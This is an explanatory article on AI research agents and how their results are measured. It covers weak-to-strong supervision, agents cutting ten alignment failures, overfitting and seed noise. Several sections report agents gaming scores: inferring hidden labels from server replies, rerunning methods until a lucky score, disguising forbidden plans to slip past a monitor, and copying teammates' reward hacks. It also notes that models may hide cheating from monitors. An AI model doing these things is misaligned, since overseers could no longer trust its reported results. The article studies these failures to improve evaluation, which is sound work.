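Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested two of the agents' methods from the chat task on maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

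A trial on a commercial model went less well. Wen and colleagues applied another of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. The method corrects the weak labels using the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and on the production data these preferences were too slight to help. The trial tested only one method, with one simple way of reading the preferences, so its failure is weak evidence about the others. Wen and colleagues also think their agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they were found on, which is a separate concern from the general one about scale.

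### How the agents gamed it

Some of the agents' entries raised the score without helping anyone learn about supervision. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also used the server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels, and kept the training runs that had scored well by luck.

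Running code is normally a sensible way to find out whether it works. It counted as cheating here only because the researchers wanted to know what a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. The score doesn't capture that, because it measures how often the agent's predictions are right, regardless of how it made them.

The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game, for example by balancing right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in the coding data, but none of them had predicted any of these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. A second test set from a different source is a standard way to catch shortcuts, but it didn't reliably catch these because it contained the same regularities. Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified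 the gamed entries.

People still did a good deal of the work. They chose the problem, the score, the models and the data, supplied the baseline methods and training code, closed loopholes, and decided which results to retest and on what. They also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their final score was a little under three times the human baseline instead of more than four times. However, giving the agents a fixed workflow made them do worse.

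Anthropic says it picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and trying ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. That seems right on this evidence, at least for problems that people can reduce to one number.

### Ten failures, several tests each

The agents in the weak-to-strong result may have learned only how to score well on the test. Researchers can partly answer this objection by scoring every method on several tests at once and holding others back. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time.

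For each failure, the agents optimised scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark is again the share of a gap that a method closes, this time between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares (the *k*th root of the product of *k* shares), so an agent can't do well by mastering one benchmark and neglecting another. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 43%, a little below the ordinary average of 50%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 0% gets zero, although its ordinary average is 60%.

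Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, and every method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, and it could not change the paper once the results came in. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed | Size of the larger model in the follow-up test |
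| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it has shown it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it reads | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% | 2× |
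| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 2× |

A model that refuses every request would score very well on many safety tests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

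They then checked the results in three ways that the agents had not been optimising for. First, they tested each failure on another benchmark, which the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Second, they used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better in almost every combination of failure and conversation length (one, three or five turns). Third, they applied the same methods to larger models, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks also held. For deception, the larger model was 4.5 times the size of the original.

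Petri is the best evidence of the three because the researchers didn't use its scores to select anything. They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to take into the later checks, so it had become a validation set. The checks also mattered, because methods from agents that optimised only one benchmark didn't generalise. That is a reason for caution about contests such as PostTrainBench, where each agent tries to raise its score on a single benchmark.

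These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the wording of a few tests, but they are weaker evidence of what happens outside the ten categories. A failure that is very rare, or that nobody has noticed, has no benchmark, so an agent has nothing to optimise. A method could also have damaged an ability that the three capability tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

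#### The comparison with human researchers

In the study, 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, contributed 30 ideas. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

In Anthropic's deception example, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas closed 20%. These averages are not directly comparable, because each run contributes only the best of about 150 attempts, while the human average includes every proposal. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score, as Chen and colleagues point out.

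The bigger difference is that the humans couldn't see a result and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that a promising idea was making the model worse at maths would presumably adjust it, as the agents did many times. So the comparison mostly measures the value of repeated testing. The agents can do this for about $4 an hour in model fees, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

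More surprisingly, the human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups first read the same survey of published methods and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. For well-studied failures, the literature may already contain most of what an experienced researcher would suggest in a day.

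In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Its best data set had only about 2,400 examples. The experiment was closer to real model development than the weak-to-strong trial on Sonnet 4. However, the agent was optimising a Petri score throughout, so Petri was no longer an independent check, as it had been for the small models.

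### Overfitting to a validation set

A score can also rise without cheating or real progress. Suppose a researcher compares 100 equally good methods on the same 1,000 questions, and each method gives correct answers 80% of the time. Chance differences in which questions are included shift a typical score by about 1.3 points in either direction. If the methods' errors are unrelated, the best of the 100 will score about 83%. The researcher would report a gain of three points, but the chosen method is no better than the others and would score about 80% on fresh questions. This is overfitting to the validation set, and an agent that submits a new version every few minutes has many chances to do it.

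Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark from September 2026, shows the effect. It has 29 machine learning tasks, and agents get 24 hours for each. The agent sees a validation score after every submission. Whenever that score is a new best, the benchmark also runs the submission on a hidden test and doesn't show the agent the result.

Each run has two curves. The validation curve shows the best score so far, so it can only rise or stay level. The hidden-test curve shows how the same submissions scored on the hidden test data, and it can fall. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was trying to make a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. At one point its validation score reached a new high, which looked like progress to the agent, while its hidden-test score dropped.

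Bespoke Labs ranks agents by their average hidden-test score over the whole run, weighted by how long they held each score. An agent that holds 0.2 for six hours and 0.5 for the remaining eighteen gets (0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 18) ÷ 24 = 0.425. Computing the same average for the validation scores allows a comparison:

relative gap = (validation average − hidden-test average) ÷ the larger of the two in absolute size

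If the averages were 0.50 and 0.45, the gap would be 10%. Bespoke Labs warns that a gap doesn't prove overfitting by itself, because the hidden test may be harder. On average, the agents' hidden-test scores kept improving throughout the 24 hours, so overfitting can't have cancelled out most of the gains. Across models, the number of submissions had a weak, slightly negative correlation with results.

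The loss looks larger on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when their final entry was chosen by test score instead of validation score. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because choosing by test score also favors entries that got lucky on the test. *AIRA_2* attributes the rest to agents reusing the validation data both to improve their entries and to choose among them, and to gaming or bugs that inflate some of the scores agents report for themselves.

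#### Why it isn't worse

When people built fresh test sets for some of the old public benchmarks, most of the improvements held up, even though researchers had reused those benchmarks for years and might have been expected to overfit to them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that this is because successful methods are short. A researcher may look at a benchmark thousands of times, but the resulting method is a brief list of familiar choices, which can't contain much information about particular test questions.

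A standard result from statistics makes this precise. Suppose the final method has to be one of *M* possibilities, listed before anyone looks at the validation data, and the data contain *n* examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every one of them differs from its true error by no more than

√( ln(2*M*/δ) ÷ 2*n* )

With 5,000 examples and δ at 5%, the limit is 1.9 percentage points for a single possibility and 4.2 for a million. The limit only slightly more than doubles because *M*, the number of possibilities, appears inside a logarithm. It becomes large when the final method can depend on the validation data in so many ways that even the logarithm is large.

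Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with agents on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling. One agent searched for a good method using a validation set. Another model summarised the method in a few tokens, and a fresh agent tried to rebuild it from only the summary and the training data. Summaries of 32 tokens were usually enough to match the original performance. In one language-modelling case, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not.

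They also tried telling the searching agent only whether each submission had beaten its previous best, without giving its score. Agents did at least as well with this one bit of feedback as with full scores. It is also a safeguard, because each reply reveals far less about the hidden labels than an exact score like the one the weak-to-strong server returned.

Agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of the 102 times an agent reached a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent had to rebuild the method from a short summary.

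Bespoke Labs found something similar. It summarized the lessons of earlier runs in a one-sentence hint and gave that to Claude Opus 5 at the start of a short run. The hidden-test score rose from 0.441 to 0.547, closing about 70% of the gap to the 0.592 that the agent reached in a full-length run of a day.

The more worrying MLE-bench figures don't necessarily contradict this. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, software outside the agent's control computed every validation score. Agents on MLE-bench often set aside their own validation data and report their own scores, so different entries may not be comparable. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that the loss may depend on the number of different validation procedures rather than the number of entries, but its experiments don't test this. If the suggestion is right, fixing the scoring procedure in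 advance would help more than limiting submissions.

### When the agent attacks the score

Short methods and hidden data protect against accidental overfitting, but they help less against an agent that looks for ways around the task. Such an agent can make a measurement nearly meaningless, as happened in June 2026 with the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about the tests that it wasn't supposed to have.

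METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

When a model gets around a problem instead of solving it, METR normally counts the run as a failure. This is reasonable for deciding whether the model did the job, but it may underestimate what the model could have done honestly. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with solving problems it didn't solve. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a horizon of this length. The upper end of the interval calculated without them is more than five years of full-time work.

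METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, not on any of the three numbers. Although the test had a fixed score and a large set of tasks, the experienced people running it still had to rely on judgement. Cheating is a general problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

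#### How often models cheat

Some models cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the other models' rates, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

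These scenarios aren't research tasks. In one, an agent that has to free up space in shared storage deletes a file that another team is using. An agent might cheat more or less often when a benchmark score is at stake, and the wording of the instructions can also change the rate. Still, the figures suggest that developers can reduce cheating a great deal, since OpenAI's latest models are at the bottom of the list less than six months after METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol.

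Even a low rate of cheating can matter in automated research, because researchers run many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. At 0.8% per run, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs involves cheating is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At 4.1% per run, it is about 98%. If cheating produces higher scores than honest work, researchers are likely to pick a run that cheated.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and only one of those reached the top three for its failure. In most of the 39, agents reran an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In the others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor, and none of these attempts did well. The evaluator kept the test questions where agents couldn't access them, so cheating gained them little.

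The 39 are only the cases that the monitor caught. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal what it is doing. Anthropic cautions that future models may not. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such things, but said that a much cleaner record in a later model could be a reason for more concern. A drop in measured cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

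Teams of agents add another problem, because agents can copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The effect carried over to new tasks, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

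Both Anthropic studies let their agents read each other's findings. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they compared only one run with the forum and one without. Vaid's results suggest that disqualifying a gamed entry, as Anthropic did in the weak-to-strong study, isn't enough if other agents can still read it on the forum.

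## Telling a real improvement from chance

An agent can be honest, keep away from the test data and still be wrong about whether it has improved anything. Unlike the result of a software test, a model's score depends partly on chance, for several reasons:

- The seed fixes the model's starting parameters and usually the order of the training data.
- AI chips don't always add up long lists of numbers in the same order. They also round as they go, so the order affects the last digits of the sum. Over thousands of training steps these differences grow, and two runs with the same seed can end up apart.
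- A test has a limited number of questions. Another set, just as good, would have suited one model slightly better and another slightly worse.
- A language model normally picks each token at random, according to its probabilities, so it may get a question right today and wrong tomorrow.

Anyone with the finished model can estimate the noise that comes from the questions and the answers, but measuring the noise that comes from training requires training the model again.

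### How many questions a comparison needs

If a model answers a share *p* of *N* unrelated questions correctly, the standard error of its score (roughly, the typical size of the chance error) is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N* )

A score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so a model that scores 60% on it could easily have scored 58% or 62% on another 500 problems of the same kind.

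By convention, researchers call a difference significant at the 95% level if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For that, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. When two models take separate tests, both scores contribute errors, and the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or about 3.1 points here. The gap would have to be 6.1 points. To bring that down to one point, each model would have to answer

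1.96² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 18,400 questions

Even this slightly understates the difficulty. If the true gap is exactly one point, the measured gap will fall below the threshold half the time. Reaching the threshold in 80% of attempts would take nearly 38,000 questions.

Researchers can do much better by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap. Suppose the new model is right and the old one wrong on 3% of the questions, and the reverse happens on 2%. The gap is one point, as before, but about 1,900 questions are now enough. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions instead of 5%, it takes about 7,700. The general rule is

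variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the two models find the same questions hard.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) set out this arithmetic for language models at a time when most published scores had no error bars. Miller estimated that a paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point gap four times out of five. Miller also warned about questions that come in groups. The reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP was three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as independent.

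How much pairing helps depends on how alike the models are. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halves the variance for a typical pair, which would cut the 18,400 questions to about 9,200. Most of the remaining noise came from randomness in the models' answers, which researchers can average away by asking each question several times. For models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, Wang calculates that a significant gap is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

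Miller advises against making the model always give its most likely answer as a shortcut for removing randomness. The shortcut changes the behaviour being tested and can turn noise that averaging would remove into noise that averaging can't remove.

In Wang's example from SWE-bench Verified, two training runs start from the same model, and one scores higher than the other at every step. The plot can mislead because every point on both curves comes from the same 500 problems, so it can't show whether another 500 would give the same order. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference, and a paired one put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's result over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a real difference.

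Benchmarks for agents are often smaller than this because each task takes so long. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, has fewer than 100 tasks. Wang argues that once models succeed at some hard tasks some of the time, a score on 80 of them is as noisy as a score on any other 80 tasks. Wang accepts one defence of small tests, that nobody can guess the answer to a really hard task, but only for the first surprising success. A single proof of a famous open problem, for example, needs no error bar.

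### How many training runs a comparison needs

Testing two trained models on more questions can show which is better, but it can't show whether a better training method or a lucky training seed caused the difference. On one question-answering benchmark, Wang found that models differing only in their training seed showed statistically significant differences more often than test noise would explain.

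In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) initially overlooked variation between seeds when fine-tuning large open models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they blamed disappointing scores on their training data, and they built five more data sets to fix it. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, so five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. The usual error bar for a test of that size, about 3.4 points either way, covers only the choice of questions, so it did not reflect the variation between seeds.

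A standard formula gives the number of runs they would have needed. Let σ be the noise (the standard deviation of the score across seeds) and Δ the true difference between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% level, the number of runs of each method is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ Δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The researcher needs 16 runs of each method if the effect is as large as the noise, and 63 if it is half as large (using the unrounded constant, 15.7). Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a 90% chance, which would have taken about 11 runs per method for their largest effect and 40 for one about half that size. They did not have the resources for either. Their noise estimate of 4.4 points is very rough because it comes from only three runs, and the true figure could plausibly be between 2.3 and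 27.7.

The formula assumes that scores scatter in a bell curve around their average, but training runs don't always. Two of the three Greek runs were nearly identical, while the third did much worse and failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight runs of an ordinary training recipe differed only in their starting parameters and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. (Perplexity is the validation loss on another scale, and lower is better.) If three runs in eight fail like this, comparing one run of the recipe with another would show a large but false effect nearly half the time.

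It also helps to pair runs by training both methods from the same seed and measuring the difference within each pair. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short warm-up on artificial text helps a model with three billion parameters. Without the warm-up, three seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. With it, the same seeds scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher, so the gain varied less than the scores. On a grammar benchmark, the same comparison gave results ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so nobody knows yet whether the warm-up helps there.

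If the seed's effects on the two methods have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs in the formula is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, the 16 runs become about two, provided the researcher already knows how large the noise is.

Many researchers still use only one run. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for nearly all its comparisons, but cites two recent comparisons of models with one to eight billion parameters that used a single run per method. *SPICE* (2026), on training across many machines, also uses one seed, and gives cost as the reason. It used the available computing to tune each method's settings instead. That is defensible, because repeating a comparison in which one method is badly tuned only makes the unfair result more precise. But small gaps between single runs are then hard to interpret.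 In a similar study that *SPICE* cites, the loss varied across seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.011, so a difference of 0.01 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

#### Cheaper estimates of the noise

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate training noise without training more models. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders, and tested the versions saved during training. A single model's score varied from one saved version to the next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 versions of one run. Benchmarks with more of this variation also tended to have larger differences between seeds. Researchers can therefore get a rough idea of a benchmark's noise from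 the saved versions of one run, but they can't tell from these whether the run itself was a failure, as three of the eight runs above were.

They also compared this wobble with how far apart a benchmark places different models:

signal-to-noise ratio = relative spread of scores between models ÷ relative wobble within one run

Researchers can raise the signal-to-noise ratio a great deal by measuring how well a model predicts the correct answer, in bits per byte, instead of counting correct answers. For small models, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the coding test MBPP. Small models get almost every problem wrong, so a continuous score separates a bad model from a slightly better one more clearly than a count of correct answers does. But the new score measures the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, which can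 be high even if the model can't solve the problem, so it is a less direct measure of the ability people care about.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't always make it easier to tell a real improvement from chance. A selection of 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the whole exam. Some of the noise came from faulty questions. In 20 subjects, at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the worst ratios.

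### Agents in the nanoGPT speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, examines whether agents can cope with this noise themselves. Prime Intellect is a company that trains AI models and builds tools for research agents. It ran 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 with as little compute as possible. In the original contest, people cut the training time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to just under three (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, *Progress over Points*, 2025). *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, found that the leading models of the time struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints.

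Prime Intellect used a version that counts training steps instead of minutes. The model has 124 million parameters, and contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and related settings. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. It started from a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. The best human claim stood at 2,600 steps, so

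share of the gap closed = (3,290 − steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

Across 153 runs, the best result was 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5, which closed 81.7% of the gap.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days to best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (best setup) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
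| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

#### The rule for claiming a record

To claim a record, an agent runs a script that trains its recipe eight times, on eight fixed seeds that the agent can't change. The eight losses must average below 3.27859, which leaves a small margin under 3.28. Prime Intellect chose the margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand claims. It made the rule this strict because agents in earlier trials had exploited the number of samples to get past the statistical test.

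If results follow a bell curve, Prime Intellect's rule implies a seed noise of about 0.0013, meaning the standard deviation between single runs that differ only in their random seed. A one-in-a-thousand result lies 3.09 standard errors from the average, so the margin of 0.00141 implies a standard error of 0.00046 for a mean of eight runs. The standard deviation of a single run is √8 times as large.

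Now suppose a recipe has a true average of exactly 3.28, and somebody reports only its best run:

| Runs tried | Average loss of the best run | Chance that the best run is below 3.27859 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2800 | 14% |
| 3 | 3.2789 | 36% |
| 8 | 3.2782 | 69% |
| 20 | 3.2776 | 95% |

The best of eight runs would average about 3.278, so the recipe would seem to pass when it shouldn't. Reporting the mean of all eight avoids this, and fixing the seeds stops an agent from redrawing them until it gets a good set. An agent can still submit many slightly different recipes. If it makes 100 separate claims for recipes that only just reach 3.28, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 10%.

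Noise also hides real improvements. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.0013, as much as the noise of a single run. If an agent tests the old and new recipes once each, on different seeds, the better recipe will look worse 24% of the time. This falls to 11% with three runs of each and about 2% with eight. The final rule protects the record from false claims, but an agent can still discard a good idea before the rule applies.

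#### What the stronger models did differently

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, none of them fundamentally new. According to Prime Intellect, the models differed in how they ran their experiments and interpreted the results. Weaker models dropped whole families of methods after testing a single seed, treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and discarded gains too small to set a record on their own. Grok 4.5 lost one useful technique twice because of bugs in its own code.

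Stronger models repeated a borderline result on three seeds, and ran all eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. After adding a change, they also retested the earlier ones and removed any that no longer helped. Claude Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already looked at under an older recipe. When Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

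The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the seed noise. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting that estimate, and these runs are concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs the agent also discovered that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses because the chips aren't deterministic, which the instructions had deliberately left out. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can test two recipes on a shared seed and detect differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect. Several models rebuilt their whole testing procedure around this.

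This shows that leading agents can work out for themselves how far to trust a noisy number, at least when the number is a single loss and a run takes little enough compute to repeat. It doesn't prove that measuring the noise caused the better results, since a more capable model would probably do both.

Agents from a few months earlier were less careful. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a trial from May in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, reaching 2,930 and 2,950, but they had access to other people's published recipes and humans intervened about 100 times. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped runs early, when the loss is a poor guide to its final value. Both models tended to keep adding changes and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the Claude agent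 did one thorough round of removing and retuning changes, it found that some were harmful, and its record improved by about 20 steps.

#### Noise in the contest between models

Comparisons between models are also noisy. Two runs of the same model and software ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising one. If runs follow a bell curve and 54 steps is a typical gap, the best of three would be about 40 steps better than an average run, so the published figures show what each model can do with several tries and some luck.

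Most models got the same advantage, so it affects the step counts more than the ranking, but it makes close results meaningless. After 24 hours Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 35 steps, less than the usual gap between two runs of the same model. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is much larger, though its run also lasted three times as long. Opus 5's ten-step lead over Kimi K3 could easily be chance. Prime Intellect claims only that the results separate the models into tiers, which is about as much as the results can support.

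The step count also depends on which rule a recipe has to pass. The contest's organisers had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. That 40-step difference is larger than a late gain of 31 steps by Claude Fable 5 that Prime Intellect singled out. Anyone comparing records from two versions of the speedrun therefore has to check which rule each one passed.

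### When other people repeat the work

Researchers who publish a result seldom face a rule like this. Some report only the best of several runs, which Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest may explain results that nobody else can reproduce. In the speedrun example, suppose one researcher publishes the best of eight runs and another then trains the identical recipe once. All nine runs are equally likely to be the best, so the new run has only a one in nine chance of beating the published figure. Otherwise, the replication will seem to fall short, even if nobody made a mistake.

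A failed replication can therefore come from luck, a missing detail or a false claim, and the second researcher often can't tell which. Asking the authors helps. Edward Raff's success rate was 63.5% overall but 85% when the authors assisted him, so many of the failures were probably due to gaps in the description rather than false results. Hicsonmez and colleagues also cite Paper2Code, a system of AI agents that writes a paper's code from its text alone and succeeds about 45% of the time. It was tested on different papers by a different standard, so the two rates are weak evidence of whether agents are worse than Raff at replication.

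Public code would settle many of these cases, but authors have begun to release it less often. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at five leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision and found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell at all five in 2025, after several years of growth. Companies may have commercial reasons to withhold code, but the researchers reject the common excuse that nobody had time to tidy it, because they see untidy code as a reason to doubt the results too.

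Good records should be easier for agents to keep than for people, because software can write them automatically. When an agent claims a speedrun record, the script saves the exact source code and all eight losses, including the bad ones. Few of the research agents that Ding and colleagues surveyed kept such records.

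## Choosing what to try and which results to trust

A researcher with enough random seeds and complete records can establish whether a change lowered the loss. Deciding whether the change was worth testing, and what to test next, takes research taste, a skill with at least four parts. Suppose a company changes its training data and the next model is worse at arithmetic.

- **Picking a problem.** Someone has to decide whether the arithmetic is worth a week of work or whether something else matters more.
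- **Designing an experiment that separates hypotheses.** The new data may contain wrong sums, or it may have crowded out older text that contained right ones. Going back to the old data would repair the model either way, so it would settle nothing. Replacing only the wrong sums with unrelated text would repair the model only if the wrong sums were the cause.
- **Reading the result.** If the arithmetic recovers halfway, both explanations may be partly right, or the seed may have been lucky.
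- **Knowing when to stop.** After three unclear experiments, the answer may be one more experiment away, or the researcher may be on the wrong track altogether.

Decisions about what to try, when to stop and which results to trust are all hard to check. The outcome often comes late, and it depends on execution, because a good idea with a bug in its code looks just like a bad idea. Researchers also see only the results of the option they chose, not what the alternatives would have produced. This matters most when deciding whether to stop, because a team that gives up too early never finds out, while a team that carries on too long can at least count the wasted GPU-hours. The interpretation of a result is the easiest part to check, because someone can repeat the experiment.

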